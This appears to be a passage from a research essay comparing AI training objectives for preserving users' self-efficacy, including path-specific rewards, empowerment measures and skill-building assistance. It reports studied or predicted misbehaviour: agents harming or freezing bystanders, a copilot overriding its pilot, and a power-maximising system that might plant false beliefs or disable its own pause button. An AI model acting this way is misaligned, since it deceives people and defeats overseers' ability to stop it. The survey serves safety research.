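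Randomisation can't make up for a bad measure, however. If the developer compared only confidence ratings, a flattering version would score higher even in a fair trial, because it really would make people feel more confident.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose changing what the system is rewarded for. They call parts of the world "delicate", such as people's political beliefs, if it is hard to specify how they should be and easy to harm them by deliberately influencing them. An applicant's confidence could reasonably count as delicate too, since the right level differs between people and one compliment can change it.

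Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward for each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing then earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

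If *a* is the assistant's reply and *Z* is the applicant's belief about their ability, ordinary training maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be after *a*)

while a path-specific objective maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be after a default reply)

Suppose a plain, neutral reply would leave the applicant's confidence at 50. The developer then counts 50 for all three responses, whatever the applicant actually feels. At a weight of 1, writing scores 135, coaching 120 and praise 100. Praise no longer raises the score, but neither does the confidence that applicants gain from coaching. This objective leaves out every effect on belief, including those that come from learning something, so there is no point in combining it with a confidence rating.

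Combining it with later unaided performance makes more sense. The assistant would then earn points for coaching that improves the applicant's skill, but not for changing their performance by changing what they believe about themselves. This would also mean not rewarding some good influence, such as honestly encouraging a capable but timid person to attempt the task.

The method is difficult to apply to real people because the developer has to estimate what an applicant would have believed after a reply they never received, and how they would then have performed. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments can't generally identify these effects without further assumptions. They suggest approximations, such as holding the belief at its starting value, but someone who works on an application for two weeks would probably have changed their mind about their ability anyway.

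Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental harm either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, where it slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. A beginner's confidence may not be stable in this sense. An assistant with no incentive to discourage the applicant could still do so by writing a better page in ten seconds than the applicant had managed in a week.

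## Objectives based on what the user is able to do

A developer could also leave beliefs out of the objective and reward an assistant for increasing what people are able to do. Machine-learning researchers call this ability "empowerment". A compliment alone would then not be rewarded, because feeling more capable does not by itself let an applicant do more. This use of the word is narrower than that of Sharma and colleagues, who want assistants to support human empowerment and are mainly concerned with whether people's beliefs are accurate and their values their own.

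### Influence measured in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring people's control by how much information their actions can carry about what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to use the idea to help real people, and they give the formula as

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*A*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

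Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is what the person does, and *S*′ is the situation a chosen number of steps later. *H* is uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. *I* is how much knowing what the person did reduces our uncertainty about the later situation. "Max" means that we use the mix of actions that makes *I* largest.

Suppose the applicant can tell the assistant that the project is for children, teenagers, parents or pensioners, and each instruction leads to a different application. If all four instructions are equally likely, the uncertainty about the application is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and knowing the instruction removes all of it. If the assistant writes one "youth" application for the first two groups and one "community" application for the others, the applicant can still give four different instructions, but they lead to only two different applications.

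four actions, four outcomes: *E* = 2 − 0 = 2 bits

four actions, two outcomes: *E* = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

An assistant that wrote the same application every time would leave the applicant with 0 bits. So would one that picked an application at random, because knowing the instruction wouldn't help anyone predict the result.

The formula doesn't include how the applicant feels. But in *Empowerment* (2013), the later state is what the agent's own sensors register, so influence that people never notice doesn't count. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates the measure to "learned helplessness", Seligman's idea that people can suffer when their actions seem to make no difference. It cites research in which people doing a control task found low empowerment frustrating and performed better when it was high. So empowerment and the feeling of being effective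 may often go together.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that increases people's empowerment doesn't have to guess what they want. Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared an assistant that increased the person's empowerment with one that inferred the person's goal from their movements.

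When the person was trapped in the centre and the assistant knew that the goal was one of two squares, inferring the goal always worked. It took 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. When the goal could be any square, inference succeeded only half the time, and the empowerment assistant still always succeeded. In the failed trials, the inferring assistant had put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. (An assistant that can talk has an easier solution, which is to ask.)

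Du and colleagues then had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with the help of a software copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the variety of positions the lander could reach in ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. They also said it made parts of the game easier. They reported somewhat more control over the lander, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

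When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Landing ends the flight and closes off every other option, so it scores poorly when the copilot is rewarded for keeping options open. Winning a grant also closes off options, because it commits the applicant to one project for a year. An assistant rewarded only for keeping the applicant's options open might keep suggesting alternatives until the deadline had passed.

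*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers and colleagues, raises a similar objection to its own method. A family that has a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, and called the result "effective empowerment". It measures the influence people exert, not the influence they could exert by acting in ways they never would. They also proved that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on people's average success across their possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. Real applicants' goals are not, since far more of them want some outcomes, such as a sound budget, than others.

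Their assistant did well in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, its partner scored an average of 91, compared with 69 with a helper that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer what the partner wanted. Its lead was smaller in the other two kitchens. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would have done.

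### Stopping at the decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so an assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train such an assistant, they took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely the next part was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation for which

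−log *P*(continuation) < *η*

With a threshold of *η*, the model must assign the whole continuation a probability above 2^(−*η*), so a threshold of 0.32 requires about 80%.

In tests with a simulated programmer, a small Llama model trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on a coding problem with both the trained model and the same model without the training, which was limited to short suggestions. The participants didn't know which was which.

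| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% of people | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The higher acceptance rate is less impressive because the trained assistant made far fewer suggestions. The averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from it and about 21 from the other assistant. The study is better evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves them less to undo. The threshold in this study was also 4, much looser than in the simulation. By the same formula, that lets the assistant continue until the probability falls to 1 in 16, so it probably still made some choices for people.

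If the method worked for funding applications, the assistant would fill in predictable text, such as the charity's registration details, and stop after "The project will". That would leave the applicant the choices that shape the project, which is one thing "count self-efficacy" could mean. But some of those choices are predictable too. If most youth clubs ask for sports equipment, the assistant might write that in before the applicant had thought about it. Beginners also often need to learn the predictable parts, such as the budget line for pension contributions.

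### Counting goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that Klyubin's measure doesn't mention goals. They measure power by roughly how many different goals a person could reach, whichever of them the person happens to have. If *V*(*g*) is the chance that someone would reach goal *g* if they tried, their power in bits is

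*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

where the sum covers all the possible goals. They set *ζ* to 2, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

The measure also accounts for people's mistakes, which partly answers the objection that more options aren't always better. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose the option that suits them more often than any other, but having more options gives them more chances to choose wrongly. The table applies their formulas to someone who is fairly error-prone (a rationality parameter of 2).

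| Options offered | Chance of choosing the right one | Klyubin's empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

An assistant that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer this person as many versions of the project as it could, whether twenty or two hundred. One that maximised the other measure would offer about six.

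Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from most of the space. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. They also worked out that, in other situations, such a system would ask for confirmation before carrying out some commands, because people make mistakes, but would eventually obey.

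More worryingly, Heitzig and Potham predict that the system might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose two charities would both benefit from a joint application, but each doubts that the other is interested. The assistant could tell each that the other is keen, and so make both keen. Heitzig and Potham also predict that the system might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very useful. They suggest penalising the system for differences between how people expect one another to behave and how they actually behave. But leaving feelings out of an objective doesn't rule out manipulation, so this approach doesn't satisfy the fifth premise by itself.

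Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar measure from explicit assumptions and connects it to the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach", which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be. It leaves testing to a companion paper. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that any such calculation needs a model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. This is a practical obstacle, because an assistant with a page of notes about a youth club has no such model.

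### Control over things nobody wants

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, whether or not anyone cares about it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proved that this can make an assistant useless. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One robot blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. This allows only 13 sequences (reaching one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or never), or 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would act like the first robot.

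The applicant's equivalent of the switches would be an assistant that offered hundreds of fonts, layouts and opening sentences but always decided what the project was for. An obvious remedy is to count only outcomes that matter to the applicant, but someone then has to list them. Even with a good list, counting bits of information isn't enough. If an assistant reliably wrote the pensioners' application whenever the applicant asked for the children's one, and vice versa, the instructions would carry as much information about the outcome as before, but the applicant would never get what they wanted.

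Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore conclude that only measures of whether people can reach their goals can guarantee anything about the power they keep. They don't claim that any of these measures is safe to maximise, and they warn that a system rewarded for people's ability to reach a set of goals could game the choice of goals.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also empower its user by taking options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

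Across four sets of 100 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In some cases it pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull it back, and stayed there blocking the way. This isn't an argument for going back to inferred goals, because assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander more often in every set, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest rate came when the assistant could freeze the bystander, which it did whenever the bystander got close to the user.

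Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did worse, and the researchers don't know how much weight each person should get. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. Under their rule, if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to someone who already has at least that much choice can make up for it.

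All of these people were simulated and moved around a grid of 25 squares, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in offices. But it could happen there too. A colleague who used to write the charity's budgets probably had a say in how it spent its money. An assistant that lets the applicant write budgets alone gives the applicant more control and the colleague less, even if the colleague has never used the assistant.

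### Power that depends on the assistant

For self-efficacy, the most serious objection to empowerment as an objective is that it counts what people can do with help, so it would treat their loss of skill as harmless until the assistant was unavailable. An assistant that writes anything on command greatly empowers people while they have it. With its help, the applicant could apply for a youth project this month and a lunch club the next, yet be unable to write either application alone.

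Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down, with some small probability, and start acting at random or even against people's interests. A simplified example with invented figures shows how this would make skill count. Suppose an assistant that writes everything lets the applicant apply for any of eight kinds of project, but leaves them able to manage only one without it. If the assistant coaches, they have time for only seven kinds with its help, but could manage four without it. Their power is then 3 bits with help and 0 without if the assistant writes, and 2.81 with help and 2 without if it coaches. If *q* is the chance of losing the assistant, coaching is better when

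(1 − *q*) × 2.81 + *q* × 2 > (1 − *q*) × 3

which is true when *q* is above about 9%.

This objective values competence as insurance against losing access to an assistant. It gives sensible results for both the charity fundraiser whose subscription might end and the applicant who can count on having some assistant next year. A perfectionist, who values achievement for its own sake, would object that it leaves out the main reason competence matters.

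A developer who wants people to keep their skills could instead include learning in the objective. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did this for software that shares control of a vehicle. Their system looks for situations where a learner does much better with help than without, on the theory that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. It steers the learner towards those situations and reduces its help there. For instance, a student who drives well on the ideal racing line may need practice recovering after drifting wide.

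They tested it with 60 people learning to race or to park in a driving simulator. The gains in unaided skill were up to seven times as large as with ordinary shared control, and people had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. The sevenfold figure may sound more impressive than it is, since any gain looks large next to a very small one. But the experiment is good evidence that people can get help and still learn.

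A similar assistant might draft the summary and leave the budget to the applicant. But writing is harder to score than driving, and a modern assistant can do almost every part of an application better than a beginner. The applicant would therefore do much better with help than without it on every section, including those far too difficult to learn from yet. The developer would need another way to tell which sections the applicant was ready for.

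### What empowerment captures

The table shows how four kinds of assistant would probably affect the applicant. These are predictions from the definitions, not measured results. "Empowerment" here means Klyubin's measure.

| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Self-efficacy for writing alone | Unaided capability | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a weak draft | No change | Rises for a while | Little change | High |
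| Writes up any project the applicant describes | Rises | Little change, or a fall | Little or no gain | High for the project, low for the wording |
| Offers hundreds of layouts but chooses the project | Can rise | Little change | No change | Low |
| Coaches the applicant | Rises slowly | Rises | Rises | High |

Empowerment comes closest to measuring what people can do with help. It also partly measures authorship, if the outcomes it counts are ones the applicant cares about. It leaves out whether people know how capable they are. Confidence affects the measure only when it changes what people do, and only in versions that account for how people really behave. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, for example, encouraging a capable but timid person to apply would count in the assistant's favour, while persuading someone to send a weak draft would not.

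The part about authorship may be the most useful, because a developer can check it without asking anyone how they feel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to estimate, from records of use, the minimum that results reveal about what people wanted. The calculation uses *P*, the share of results that match what the person wanted, and *c*, the share that would match by chance:

minimum = *P* log₂(*P*/*c*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *c*))

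Suppose applicants want one of four kinds of project equally often, each application suits just one kind, and 90% of applications suit the kind the applicant wanted. *P* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.25, which gives 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If the assistant instead writes applications so vague that each suits all four kinds, every applicant gets one that fits, but *P* and *c* are both 1 and the result is 0 bits. A satisfaction survey might not detect this, since nobody received the wrong application.

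Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using this figure to monitor a system, not to train it. The figure can't show whether applicants could have written anything themselves. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring people's control over their decisions separately from their skills and self-efficacy, and advises against combining them into a single score. With a single score, an assistant could offset an applicant's lost skill by offering them more choices.
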